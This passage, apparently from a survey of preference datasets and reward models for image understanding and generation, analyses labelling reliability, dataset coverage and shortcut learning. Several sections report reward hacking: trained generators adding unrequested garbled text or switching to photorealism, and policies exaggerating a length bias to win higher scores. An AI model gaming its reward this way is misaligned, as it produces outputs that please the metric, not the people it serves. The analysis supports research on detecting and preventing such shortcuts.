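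Maerten and colleagues also tested pairs on which users disagreed. The personal model was right in 61.4% of these cases for known users and 55.2% for new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model that gives each image the same score for every user can also do better than guessing here. If ten people prefer one image and five prefer the other, always choosing the majority's favorite is right for two thirds of them. The result for known users therefore doesn't prove that the personal model predicts individual taste better than a model that follows the majority.

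Some apparent differences in taste are also noise. On a slider, people rarely give two images the same score even when they like them equally, and the usual test counts any difference as a preference. When Maerten and colleagues excluded pairs whose ratings differed by less than one step on the five-step scale, the personal model's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. Individual ratings therefore need their own reliability check, ideally by showing some images to the same person twice.

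A blind comparison by Maerten and colleagues gives more direct evidence that taste matters. They used several reward models to rewrite 18 prompts and generate new images, and collected 7,650 comparisons. They reported the results as Elo scores, the scale used for chess ratings, which relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

| How the researchers optimised the image | Elo score |
|---|---|
| For the person judging it | 1065 |
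| For another participant | 1038 |
| Not at all | 1016 |
| With HPSv3 | 959 |
| With Q-Align, a general quality model | 922 |

A 27-point lead means that people preferred an image made for them to one made for someone else about 54% of the time. This effect of individual taste is small, and the study personalised images for only six people. Optimising images with the general reward models had a larger effect, making people like them less than the originals.

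Without individual records, it can also be hard to tell whose taste a dataset represents. When Maerten and colleagues optimised images for younger users, the colours became more saturated. They suspect that general reward models reflect the taste of whichever group supplied most of the labels. This may apply to models trained on HPDv3, as 89% of its annotators were between 18 and 40. But the link between age and saturation comes from a model's predictions, and a direct comparison of ratings from older and younger people would be stronger evidence.

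### People or models as annotators

If human labellers are inconsistent, a developer might prefer to have AI models label the pairs. VisionPrefer, an image-generation dataset, contains about 1.2 million model-generated preferences covering several aspects of each image. Wu and colleagues list it among datasets at risk of inheriting the labelling model's biases.

How much a project saves by using a model instead of human annotators depends on the material. At HPDv3's average times, people would need between 1,900 and 3,200 hours to make 1.2 million single choices between images, which a large project could pay for. Long answers about images take much longer to judge, at over eight minutes per question in MM-RLHF, which nevertheless used paid human annotators. GPT-4o agreed with the human order in 74% of MM-RLHF's test pairs, so using it as the annotator would have changed about one label in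 four.

Models agree with each other more than people do. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a project that generates preference data in Chinese, had three doctoral students and six language models judge pairs of answers to the same 300 prompts. The answers contained only text, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Annotators compared | Range of agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|
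| Two people | 77–80% | 78% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% | 83% |
| Two models | 90–96% | 93% |

Models that agree with each other could all be making the same mistakes, so the middle row is more informative. It shows that, on average, a person agreed with a model more often than with another person. If every pair has one better answer and people and models make errors independently, two people who agree 78% of the time are each right about 88% of the time, and a model that agrees with them 83% of the time is right about 94% of the time.

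Those assumptions can't be quite right. Two models with 94% accuracy and independent errors would agree 88% of the time, but these agreed 93% of the time, so they evidently share some errors or some preferences that the students don't have. Agreement among six models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent judges. If students and models share a bias, for example towards longer answers, the 94% estimate is also too high.

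The procedure may also have favoured the models. The models scored each answer for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, with the answers presented in both orders, and Jin and colleagues averaged the scores with equal weights. The students chose between two answers or declared a tie, so some of their disagreement may come from weighing these qualities differently. A more detailed guideline would have reduced such disagreement.

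EditReward (Wu et al.) tested more recent models on images. It used ImagenHub, a benchmark of edited images with three human ratings each, and measured how closely a model's scores follow people's with a rank correlation (multiplied by 100 here). The correlation was 41.8 between two people, 41.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40.9 for GPT-5. On this measure, a model could replace a single human rater with almost no loss.

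Human agreement on ImagenHub is low, and its three-point scale allows few fine distinctions. Wu and colleagues favoured edits of similar quality when building EditReward-Bench, where GPT-5 reproduced all the relations among four edits in only 12.8% of cases, compared with 1.4% for random answers. The comparison doesn't include individual human annotators, who might also find these edits hard to order. GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o by 6 points on GenAI-Bench but trailed it by 3.5 points on AURORA-Bench. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have since had successors, and these mixed results are a reason to test each successor before trusting its labels.

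### Dividing the work between people and models

Many projects use both people and models to produce labels. Seed1.5-VL's annotators, for example, started from a reward model's ranking. Such suggestions can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

If two annotators judge independently and are each right 75% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of pairs. If both are then shown suggestions from a model that is also right 75% of the time, and each accepts half of them without checking, their agreement rises to 72% while their accuracy stays at 75%. A developer could detect this by hiding or reversing the suggested ranking for a random sample of answers.

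Another approach is to let a model label everything and ask people about the pairs it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed such a method for text. A language model first labels all pairs, following a description of the task and a few examples. The researchers then train a reward model on these labels and apply it to the same pairs. For each pair, they calculate

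Δ = score of the labelled winner − score of the labelled loser

A large positive Δ means the label fits the general pattern in the data. A near-zero or negative Δ means the label fits poorly, either because the pair is hard or because the label is wrong.

The researchers sort the pairs by Δ and look for the points where the curve bends sharply. They keep the labels at the top and automatically reverse those at the very bottom, where the reward model's scores strongly contradict them. People label the uncertain pairs just above the bottom group. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels and the trusted ones, and repeat the process.

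Xu and colleagues report that, on HH-RLHF and the summary dataset TL;DR, this method matched a fully human-labelled dataset with 6% to 7% of the human annotation. Models trained on the resulting data did better on the final tasks than models trained on all the human labels. One explanation is that the human labels contained random errors that the reward model smoothed out.

RLTHF and HPDv3++ both treat disagreement between a label and a reward model as a warning sign. HPDv3++ uses models to check human labels and deletes the ones they reject. RLTHF has people check a model's labels, and most of the doubtful pairs get a new human judgement. This makes better use of hard cases than deleting them.

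However, the method finds only errors that stand out from the rest of the labels. If the language model consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn the same preference and give pairs labeled that way a high Δ, so their labels look trustworthy. People check a sample of the trusted pairs, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000. If a bias had made 5% of the trusted labels wrong, it would appear in about five of the checked pairs, which is easy to mistake for ordinary disagreement.

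## Which tasks, outputs and quality levels are covered

Careful labels are of limited use if a dataset lacks the kinds of comparisons that a reward model will later have to make. A reward model trained on descriptions of horses may be unreliable on bar charts, however accurate its training labels are. Coverage depends on the tasks in the dataset, the models that produced the outputs, and how good or bad those outputs are. A dataset can be broad in one respect and narrow in another, for instance if it contains many kinds of questions but only one model's answers.

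Early preference datasets for multimodal understanding models often covered a narrow range of questions, images and answers. According to Amirloo and colleagues, LLaVA-RLHF took its questions from a single instruction dataset, its images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and its answers from LLaVA. VLFeedback was broader, with questions from nine datasets and answers from 12 models.

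### How MM-RLHF's questions were chosen

Zhang and colleagues built MM-RLHF from existing datasets, including VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF, and split longer dialogues into single questions. This gave them over 10 million samples, from which they selected about 30,000 for annotation.

Most of the image questions in the pool needed only short answers, so they first changed the mix to a 4:5:1 ratio of long, short and multiple-choice questions. A question counted as "long" if GPT-4o's answer ran to more than 128 characters, or roughly 25 words.

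| Type of image question | Share of the pool | Target share | Questions in MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 12.2% | 40% | 9,575 |
| Short answer | 83.7% | 50% | 12,063 |
| Multiple choice | 4.1% | 10% | 2,125 |

With the pool's original proportions, the same number of image questions would have included only about 2,900 with long answers.

To vary the pictures, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to convert each one into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. They grouped the pictures into 100 clusters and sampled from every cluster. If, for example, circuit diagrams made up one picture in 1,000 and formed their own cluster, taking the same number of pictures from each cluster would raise their share to one in 100. Zhang and colleagues kept questions with similar wording because "What is in this picture?" is a different task for each picture.

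This method balances only the features that CLIP represents. It uses a version of CLIP that shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so it can hardly distinguish a very detailed photograph from a smaller copy. For videos, it uses only the first frame, which shows the setting but not what happens in it.

The safety questions, assembled separately, come partly from VLGuard, a public collection with over 2,000 harmful samples. They also include 850 new samples on topics such as privacy and violence, and 500 pictures with small alterations designed to mislead a model. A check by hand confirmed that each altered picture made LLaVA-OV-7B hallucinate.

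### Where the aligned models improved

Zhang and colleagues used the full dataset to align three understanding models with DPO and Dynamic Reward Scaling. The table shows some results for LLaVA-OV-7B, the largest of the three.

| Area | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | LLaVA-Wild, score | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| Conversation | WildVision, win rate | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Safety | Average of six failure rates (lower is better) | 40.2% | 13.9% |
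| Reading text | OCRBench | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Charts | ChartQA | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| High resolution | MME-RealWorld, English | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| High resolution | RealWorldQA | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| Several images | LLaVA-Next-Interleave | 60.9% | 61.1% |
| Several images | MMMU-Pro | 14.5% | 15.8% |

The largest gains were in conversation and safety, both deliberately included in the selection. Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe behaviour fell by at least half, but it did so only for LLaVA-OV-7B. The average failure rate fell by 28% for LLaVA-OV-0.5B and by 17% for the 1-billion-parameter InternVL model.

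Two of the six failure rates come from VLGuard, which also supplied training data, and they include some of the largest improvements. Without them, LLaVA-OV-7B's average failure rate still falls from 25% to 12%, so the gain isn't limited to that source. The altered pictures in the training data brought no clear benefit. In a test with 100 such pictures, the share of successful attacks rose from 37% to 40%. Perhaps 500 examples were too few, or the test used a different kind of alteration.

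LLaVA-OV-7B did slightly worse on all three high-resolution tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to MM-RLHF having few high-resolution images, since they selected for image similarity and not for resolution. This is plausible, but most tests with fixed answers changed little, whatever the resolution. For example, accuracy on Video-MME, a multiple-choice video test, went from 58.29% to 58.33% without captions, while the score on VideoChatGPT, a video test where GPT-4o judges free-form answers, rose from 2.87 to 3.22.

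The hallucination results suggest the same. On MMHal-Bench, the average score GPT-4o gave rose from 3.22 to 4.08, while the share of answers containing a hallucination stayed at 38.54%. Alignment seems to have changed how LLaVA-OV-7B answers more than what it can recognise in a picture. GPT-4o also wrote some of the answers that annotators ranked, so training may have moved the model towards a style that GPT-4o scores highly. Researchers could test whether coverage limits the high-resolution results by adding detailed pictures to MM-RLHF and repeating the training.

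The improvement on multi-image tasks was unexpected because MM-RLHF has no data designed for them. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement significant and credit the dataset's variety. All three models improved on both tests, so some of the effect is probably real, but no gain exceeded 1.4 points. Zhang and colleagues also used an MMMU-Pro setting that presents each question as a single screenshot, so its results are weak evidence about how well the models compare several images.

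### MM-RLHF compared with LLaVA-RLHF

Zhang and colleagues also compared several ways of creating preference pairs for LLaVA-OV-7B. In one run, the questions and the reward model both came from LLaVA-RLHF. In others, LLaVA-OV-7B generated up to eight answers to each MM-RLHF question, and different reward models ranked the answers to create pairs for DPO. The last run used MM-RLHF's human-ranked answers directly.

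Better reward models brought small gains, but Zhang and colleagues describe the results of such self-improvement as far inferior to those of training on the human-ranked pairs. They suggest that reward models trained on everyday photographs and dialogue can't provide a useful signal for charts or mathematics. If so, narrow coverage would be a problem even for a developer with good new questions, because the reward model couldn't rank the answers.

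The model itself also limited the range of quality. On some difficult multiple-choice questions, all eight of its answers were wrong, so even a perfect reward model could not have chosen a correct one. Eight independent attempts by a model that is right 10% of the time would include at least one correct answer 57% of the time, but this model sometimes gave the same wrong answer all eight times.

Besides their labels, the human-ranked pairs had the advantage of answers written by stronger models, so LLaVA-OV-7B could learn from solutions it would not have found itself. MM-RLHF is also larger than LLaVA-RLHF, which has 10,000 pairs. A fairer test of task coverage would use 10,000 pairs from each dataset, with the same annotators judging answers from the same models.

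### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an open model to judge other models' answers. It can score one answer or compare two, and it explains its decision. The training data contains 73,000 single-answer scores assigned by GPT-4o and 40,000 comparisons from VLFeedback, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic on the 170 pairs from MM-RLHF, having it both compare the answers in each pair and score them separately. The table shows its preference accuracy.

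| Questions | LLaVA-Critic, comparing | LLaVA-Critic, scoring | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 54% | 49% | 95% |
| Video | 52% | 40% | 80% |
| Safety | 28% | 62% | 72% |
| Short answer | 24% | 38% | 56% |
| Multiple choice | 23% | 38% | 69% |
| All | 35% | 45% | 74% |

They suspect that LLaVA-Critic has overfitted to its training data, which they describe as mostly conversations and real-world images. The comparison results fit this explanation, since accuracy was much lower on short and multiple-choice questions than on long answers. The separate scores fit it less well, because they were most accurate on safety. Xiong and colleagues also included medical images, text-heavy images and academic questions, so the training data was broader than this criticism suggests.

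The overall results are below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because of ties. LLaVA-Critic was trained on 5,000 tied pairs, and scoring responses separately can also produce ties. If it called half of the pairs ties and judged 70% of the rest correctly, its accuracy would be 35% on a test that counted every tie as an error.

Task coverage also can't explain why LLaVA-Critic did so much worse than GPT-4o on questions with long answers, the type closest to its training data. The source of the answers may matter, because the test answers came from some of the strongest models of 2024, while the comparisons in LLaVA-Critic's training data mostly involved older and weaker ones. A judge that has learned to spot obvious errors, such as a farmer who isn't in the image, may miss a subtler error in an otherwise excellent description.

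*BaseReward* provides a more controlled comparison by training several kinds of reward model on the same mix of about 200,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, VLFeedback and RLHF-V, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the default base model. One kind writes the number of the better answer, and another has the usual layer that outputs a score. The table shows their accuracy on four parts of Multimodal RewardBench, along with that of a version that names the better answer without any preference training.

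| Task | Names the better answer, untrained | Names the better answer, trained | Outputs a score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 77.7% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| Mathematics | 65.9% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Coding | 59.6% | 55.5% | 49.3% |
| Safety and bias | 77.6% | 75.3% | 42.9% |

Training improved both kinds of model on image questions and mathematics. But on coding and safety, the trained models did worse than the untrained one, and the score model fell below 50%. The training mix has little material on either topic. A new score layer has to learn how to rate answers from the preference pairs alone, whereas a model that names the better answer can still use what it learned about code and safety in pre-training. If most training pairs favour the more informative answer, a score model might learn to rate a refusal below a harmful but detailed reply.

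According to the paper, score models should catch up once their training data includes the missing material. Its dataset comparison, described earlier, supports this: text-only datasets with plenty of safety and mathematics improved multimodal judgement. Written reasoning can also compensate for missing data. R1-Reward, which reasons at length before choosing and was also trained with reinforcement learning, reached 79.6% on coding and 99.6% on safety with the same data. On the general questions of VL-RewardBench, it scored 64.8%, below the score model's 79.8%.

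### Photographs and newer generators

Image reward models have a similar problem when generators improve. The generated images in HPDv2 came from models no newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0. Ma and colleagues extended HPDv2 into HPDv3 by generating more images for its 103,700 prompts with newer models such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They also added users' choices from Midjourney.

To represent the upper end of the quality range, 57,759 photographs were collected from the internet in 12 categories, such as animals, food and architecture. An automatic predictor of aesthetic quality selected the top 10% in each category. An AI model then described each photograph, and image generators used the descriptions as prompts. Annotators could therefore compare a real photograph of, for example, a country road with generated versions of the same scene.

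When a pair contains a photograph and a generated image, the photograph has an advantage because its description was written to match it. A reward model could also learn to prefer signs that an image came from a camera. Those signs help it choose between a photograph and a generated image, but probably not between two generated images, which is the comparison developers need during training.

Ma and colleagues tested older reward models on both datasets. MPS is the model trained on MHP's four dimensions, and PickScore learned from Pick-a-Pic.

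| Reward model | Accuracy on HPDv2 | Accuracy on HPDv3 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 83.5% | 64.3% | −19.2 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | −18.0 |
| Aesthetic Score Predictor | 76.8% | 59.9% | −16.9 |
| CLIP | 65.1% | 48.6% | −16.5 |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | −14.2 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | −8.5 |

CLIP, which was never trained on preference pairs, lost 16.5 points between HPDv2 and HPDv3, more than PickScore did. HPDv3 must therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to the older preference data, so the drops for MPS and PickScore can't be attributed solely to training on outdated images. HPSv3's growing lead over these two models is a better measure of what its training added. Its lead over MPS grew from 1.9 points on HPDv2 to 12.6 on HPDv3, and its lead over PickScore grew from 5.6 to 11.3.

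### A larger base model or better coverage

HPSv3 differs from the older reward models in more than its data. MPS, HPSv2 and PickScore all build on CLIP, while HPSv3 builds on Qwen2-VL-7B, a much larger model that can also answer questions about images. Ma and colleagues trained three base models on the same data under the same conditions:

| Base model | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
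| CLIP | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

On HPDv3, changing the base model from CLIP to Qwen2-VL-7B raised accuracy by 13.4 points, slightly more than HPSv3's lead over MPS. The CLIP model trained on the new data scored 63.5%, lower than two CLIP models trained on older data, PickScore (65.6%) and HPSv2 (65.3%). Wider coverage alone therefore brought no visible benefit, even on the test where it was expected to help.

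The training conditions may have suited Qwen2-VL better than CLIP. It may also be that only a larger model can use such varied data, as with mathematics and code in the WorldPM experiments. Training Qwen2-VL-7B on HPDv2 or Pick-a-Pic alone would show how much of HPSv3's lead comes from HPDv3. Without that run, the lead isn't evidence that wider coverage helps.

### Large and small differences in quality

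A dataset that covers a wide range of quality may still not train a model to make fine distinctions. Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to score images from 11 generators. Stable Diffusion 2.0 averaged −0.24, Stable Diffusion XL 8.20 and FLUX.1-dev 10.43. The top four generators were within 0.3 points of each other. If these are treated as plain Bradley-Terry scores, people would almost always choose FLUX.1-dev over Stable Diffusion 2.0, but with a gap of 0.3 they would choose the higher-scoring image 57% of the time.

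A reward model can correctly order most pairs of images from unequal generators by recognising the older generator, but this won't help it rank two images from the same strong generator. Ma and colleagues report that PickScore worked well for weak generators but struggled with mid-range ones. They also criticise HPSv2 for giving Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev the same average score. But their own HPSv3 scores these three within 0.2 points of each other, so HPSv2 may not have been far wrong.

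Reinforcement learning compares images from a single generator, so *HPSv3++* took all the pairs in HPDv3++ from Qwen-Image, a newer generator that HPDv3 doesn't cover. The paper argues that pairs from unequal generators might encourage reward hacking.

But annotators formed each pair by choosing the best and worst of six images, which still favours large differences in quality. If image quality is normally distributed, the average gap between the best and worst of six is about 2.2 times the average gap between two random images. HPDv3++ therefore covers few of the subtle differences between images from the same generator.

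Training on the new labels improved accuracy on Qwen-Image pairs, but accuracy on HPDv3 fell slightly, from 77.6% to 76.5%. HPDv3 accuracy rose to 86.7% only in the second training stage, which used unlabelled images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. Part of the loss in that stage ranks images from different generators, presumably with the stronger generator's image as the winner. HPDv3 contains many pairs from generators of unequal strength, so learning which generator is stronger could explain much of the gain.

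If so, the second stage relied on the kind of comparison that HPDv3++ was designed to avoid. This can't be the whole explanation, because that stage also raised accuracy on pairs from Qwen-Image alone.

### Whether a wider spread means better judgement

*HPSv3++* also measured how much scores vary among images for the same prompt. During reinforcement learning, the standard deviation fell from 1.07 to 0.82 with HPSv3, but rose from 1.23 to 2.67 with HPSv3++. The paper interprets the fall as HPSv3 losing its ability to distinguish quality, and the rise as evidence that HPSv3++ keeps that ability.

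The fall could also occur because a generator's images become more similar as training proceeds, as the paper notes. If their quality becomes more similar too, an accurate reward model should give them closer scores, and a wider spread would exaggerate small differences.

HPSv3++ was also trained to spread its scores. With s for the standard deviation of the scores in an unlabelled group, one part of its loss is

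spread loss = −log(1 + s)

The loss falls whenever s rises, whether or not the scores are in the right order. Another part of the loss encourages a larger increase in spread for later stages of reinforcement learning. The reward model receives the stage as an input between 0 and 1. Changing only this number from 0 to 1 raised the spread from 0.99 to 1.21 for Qwen-Image and from 0.72 to 1.05 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images stayed the same, so a more accurate assessment of their quality can't explain the increase.

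A uniform increase in spread may not even affect the generator. GRPO, the method behind these experiments, normally converts each score r into an advantage by comparing it with the scores of the other images for the same prompt:

advantage = (r − average score) / standard deviation

Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 3, 6 and 9. Stretching the scores changes the advantages only if it alters the scores' order or relative distances.

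The spread can still indicate whether a reward model is familiar with a generator. After the first training stage, it doubled for Qwen-Image, from 2.79 to 5.63, but hardly changed for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was already familiar to the original reward model. Accuracy on Qwen-Image pairs also improved in that stage. But training the model to maximise the spread on new unlabelled images left its accuracy on HPDv3 at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps, and minimising the spread lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

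A direct test would have people compare pairs of images generated late in reinforcement learning. They should prefer the higher-scored image 69% of the time when the scores differ by 0.82, and 94% of the time when they differ by 2.67. If they choose it much less often, the wider spread in scores reflects overconfidence.

The generators' results are better evidence for HPSv3++ than the spread. People preferred the Qwen-Image version trained with HPSv3++. The researchers also used GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The table shows the results after 500 training steps.

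| Generator | Before training | Trained with HPSv3 | Trained with HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 94.7% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87.0% | 82.5% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 86.9% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

HPSv3++ has a clear advantage over HPSv3 on FLUX.1-dev and a smaller one on Stable Diffusion XL, while the two reward models are almost equal on Qwen-Image. But CLIPScore, another measure of how well images match their prompts, fell further with HPSv3++ than with HPSv3 on both Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev. HPSv3++ also has a newer base model and a different loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from the data.

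Stable Diffusion XL scored lower on GenEval after reinforcement learning than before it, with both reward models. The second training stage of HPSv3++ had included images that Stable Diffusion XL generated at several points during its reinforcement learning, but these images had no human labels.

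## What reward models learn besides the intended preference

One possible reason for Stable Diffusion XL's lower GenEval scores is that a reward model learns more than the preference people meant to express. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the model finds a feature that separates chosen from rejected outputs, even a shallow bias such as frequent use of a certain word. Researchers call such a bias a shortcut, or a spurious correlation, if it works only on data like the training set.

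### How optimization turns a tendency into a rule

Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate of two descriptions of a photograph, and the chosen description happens to be the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that measures only length can match this rate by scoring the longer description 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is 70%. It orders 70% of the pairs correctly without using the photographs, and its average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

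A better reward model also checks the description against the photograph. If this check alone picks out the chosen description in 80% of pairs, it justifies a reward gap of 1.39. If length and the visual check are independent clues, the loss is lowest when the model adds their reward gaps together. A shorter but apparently more accurate description then wins by only 0.54 instead of 1.39. The model still orders 80% of pairs correctly, the same share as it would without using length, so measuring its preference accuracy doesn't reveal the length bias.

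A policy can vary length far more than the training pairs do. If the longer description in a pair usually has one extra sentence, and the score rises in proportion to length, two unnecessary sentences add 1.69 to the score, more than the 1.39 added for matching the photograph.

Strong optimization magnifies the error further. In the derivation of DPO, the best policy for a reward r multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), apart from a common factor. Take two equally accurate descriptions that the policy originally writes equally often, with scores that differ by 0.85 because of length:

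| β | How often the trained policy writes the longer one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

The policy reproduces the tendency in the data when β is 1, but writes the longer description almost every time when β is 0.1. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model limits the damage. ByteDance Seed kept a small penalty for this purpose on prompts that its reward model scored, and used none on tasks with checkable answers.

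### Length and presentation

Real datasets differ in whether the chosen answer tends to be the longer one. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found that the chosen answer is longer in 59.8% of VLFeedback's pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's, but in only 31.5% of POVID's. The RLHF-V figure is surprising because deleting a false statement makes an answer shorter. Annotators must usually have added or replaced text, so shorter chosen answers probably don't explain why models give less detail after training on these corrections.

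Researchers can test for a length shortcut by balancing the test set so that the chosen answer is longer in half of the pairs. When Li and colleagues did this, the accuracy of reward models that read only the text fell slightly but stayed high, so length was not the only shortcut in the text.

Developers can balance the training data in the same way. Discarding pairs after annotation wastes labels, since a set of 100,000 pairs in which annotators preferred the longer answer 70% of the time shrinks to 60,000. ByteDance Seed avoided this waste by balancing the lengths of the answers before annotators saw them. If people prefer longer answers because they contain more information, strict balancing by either method would hide part of that preference.

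Presentation can also mislead a judge. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) tested judges on 4,000 pairs, including visual reasoning problems where some answers contain sketches or other images. GPT-5 chose correctly in 88.2% of cases when the better answer contained images and the worse one only text, but in 38.9% when the text-only answer was better. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9 points.

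These judges are general models that followed written instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the bias comes from a preference dataset. The same test works for any reward model if the test set includes both pairs where the plainer output is better and pairs where it is worse. A training set also needs both kinds, with enough of the first.

### Judging the text without the image

A reward model for an understanding model should need the image to judge an answer. Li and colleagues removed the images to test whether this holds. They trained reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open understanding model, on each of three datasets and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

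| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Reward models that never received images were almost as accurate as those that always did. On RLHF-V, the only one of the three datasets with human corrections, the difference was six pairs out of 400. Some of the text-only accuracy may be legitimate, since a reader can often recognise an incoherent or implausible answer without the picture.

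Much of what the reward models learned did not carry over to other datasets. Models given images averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The one trained on POVID scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

To measure the role of text in this drop, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model trained on the same data ordered the pair correctly. The model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on the rest. This gap probably overstates the effect of text, because both models would tend to fail on mislabeled or very close pairs. Comparing two models that both use images but were trained from different random seeds would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty alone.

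Their remedy trains both models side by side and multiplies the loss on each pair by

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with the image)

Suppose the model with the image scores both responses in a pair equally, giving a loss of 0.69. If the text-only model ranks the pair correctly with a score gap of 3, the pair's weight is 0.07. If it ranks the pair wrongly with the same gap, the weight is 0.81, so the pair counts 12 times as much. A pair that both models get equally wrong has a weight of 0.5, so a wrong label doesn't in itself raise a pair's weight. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

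Developers can also remove the shortcut from the data. For example, they can use paired images, like the earlier photographs of a red and a blue fence, so that the text alone can't reveal the label. ByteDance Seed used a simpler filter on mathematics and science problems for reinforcement learning, removing those that a model could solve from the text alone or with a caption in place of the picture.

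More data of the same kind hardly helped. A reward model trained on 3,000 of VLFeedback's questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, and one trained on all 79,000 averaged 79.3%. A model trained on POVID's 16,000 questions scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, compared with 67.3% for the one trained on the small VLFeedback sample. The number of pairs doesn't explain this difference, because each VLFeedback question has four answers, so 3,000 questions can supply up to 18,000 pairs, about as many as POVID has.

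### Traces of editing

POVID, whose rejected answers contain inserted errors, has the clearest text shortcut. Li and colleagues noticed that the inserted text often describes details the question didn't ask about. A reward model can reject an answer for containing such details without checking whether they are true. When they slightly changed the wording of both answers in one example, neither the text-only model nor the model with images gave the correct answer the higher score.

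ByteDance Seed reports that reward models trained on pairs of original and edited answers tend to learn the pattern that separates the two, and that such data often fails to generalise. It cites three other studies for this and presents no experiment of its own. In one of them, by Amirloo and colleagues, reward models trained on RLHF-V did far worse than guessing on POVID pairs, and vice versa.

Li and colleagues tested the same two transfers and found accuracies of 75.0% from RLHF-V to POVID and 47.8% in the other direction. These results still show poor generalisation, but not the consistent reversal expected from a model that only detects edits. The strength of this shortcut may depend on the base model or training details.

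Any dataset that creates rejected outputs by adding mistakes carries the same risk. Such outputs include the damaged copies that MM-RLHF's annotators made of equally good answers, the VLFeedback answers that GPT-4 rewrote with errors, and web captions with one falsified detail. Generated images may have the same problem if an editing tool leaves recognisable textures around an inserted fault.

Developers can test for edit traces by training a text-only model to identify the edited answer. They can also test the finished reward model on pairs where the edited answer is better and on pairs where it is worse. If the reward model mainly detects editing, it will do well on one group and have accuracy below 50% on the other.

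One remedy is to have the same editor rewrite both answers, adding an error to one and harmlessly rephrasing the other, so that both contain traces of editing. Another is to mix inserted errors with corrections. ByteDance Seed's rankings of answers to questions with known solutions avoid editing, because the same process writes the right and wrong answers.

### A preference reward trained on five million votes

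Reward models for image generation can learn another shortcut. Both images in a pair have the same prompt, so a model can often predict the choice from their appearance alone. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes. It measures overall appeal, including composition and beauty, but doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows its prompt. To make the model less sensitive to superficial features, they slightly varied the colours and brightness of the training images and added noise.

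They used this reward model to train FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters. The reward kept rising, but image quality, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, soon stopped improving and then declined. The best version won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator. It won less than half of the comparisons on faithfulness to the prompt, and that share kept falling as training continued.

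Ban and colleagues attribute the decline to the single overall score, which lets a generator make up for a missing object with a more attractive picture. In the earlier cups example, a vote for the prettier image doesn't record that the third cup is missing. Training with PickScore led to the same loss of faithfulness.

They therefore added three finer signals. AI models supplied them, so they needed no new preference votes:

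- **Requested content.** Gemini 3 Pro turned each of 10,000 training prompts into about 18 yes/no questions, such as whether an image contains skulls and whether the skulls are tiny. Qwen3.6-27B answers them for every new image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. If there are no skulls, the question about their size also counts as "no".
- **Unwanted content.** A second set of questions checks for additions that the user didn't ask for, such as stars behind the spaceship with "no background". This score applies only to strict prompts. For "cat in red moccasins", a generator may add a setting of its own.
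- **Reward hacking.** The researchers examined 205 failures of a trained generator and found two recurring exploits. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it turned illustrations into photorealistic pictures. They wrote a detector question for each.

The first three scores in the system are overall appeal, requested content and unwanted content. Each is converted to z, its distance from the batch average in standard deviations, and the total reward is

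R = z_appeal + z_requested + s · z_unwanted

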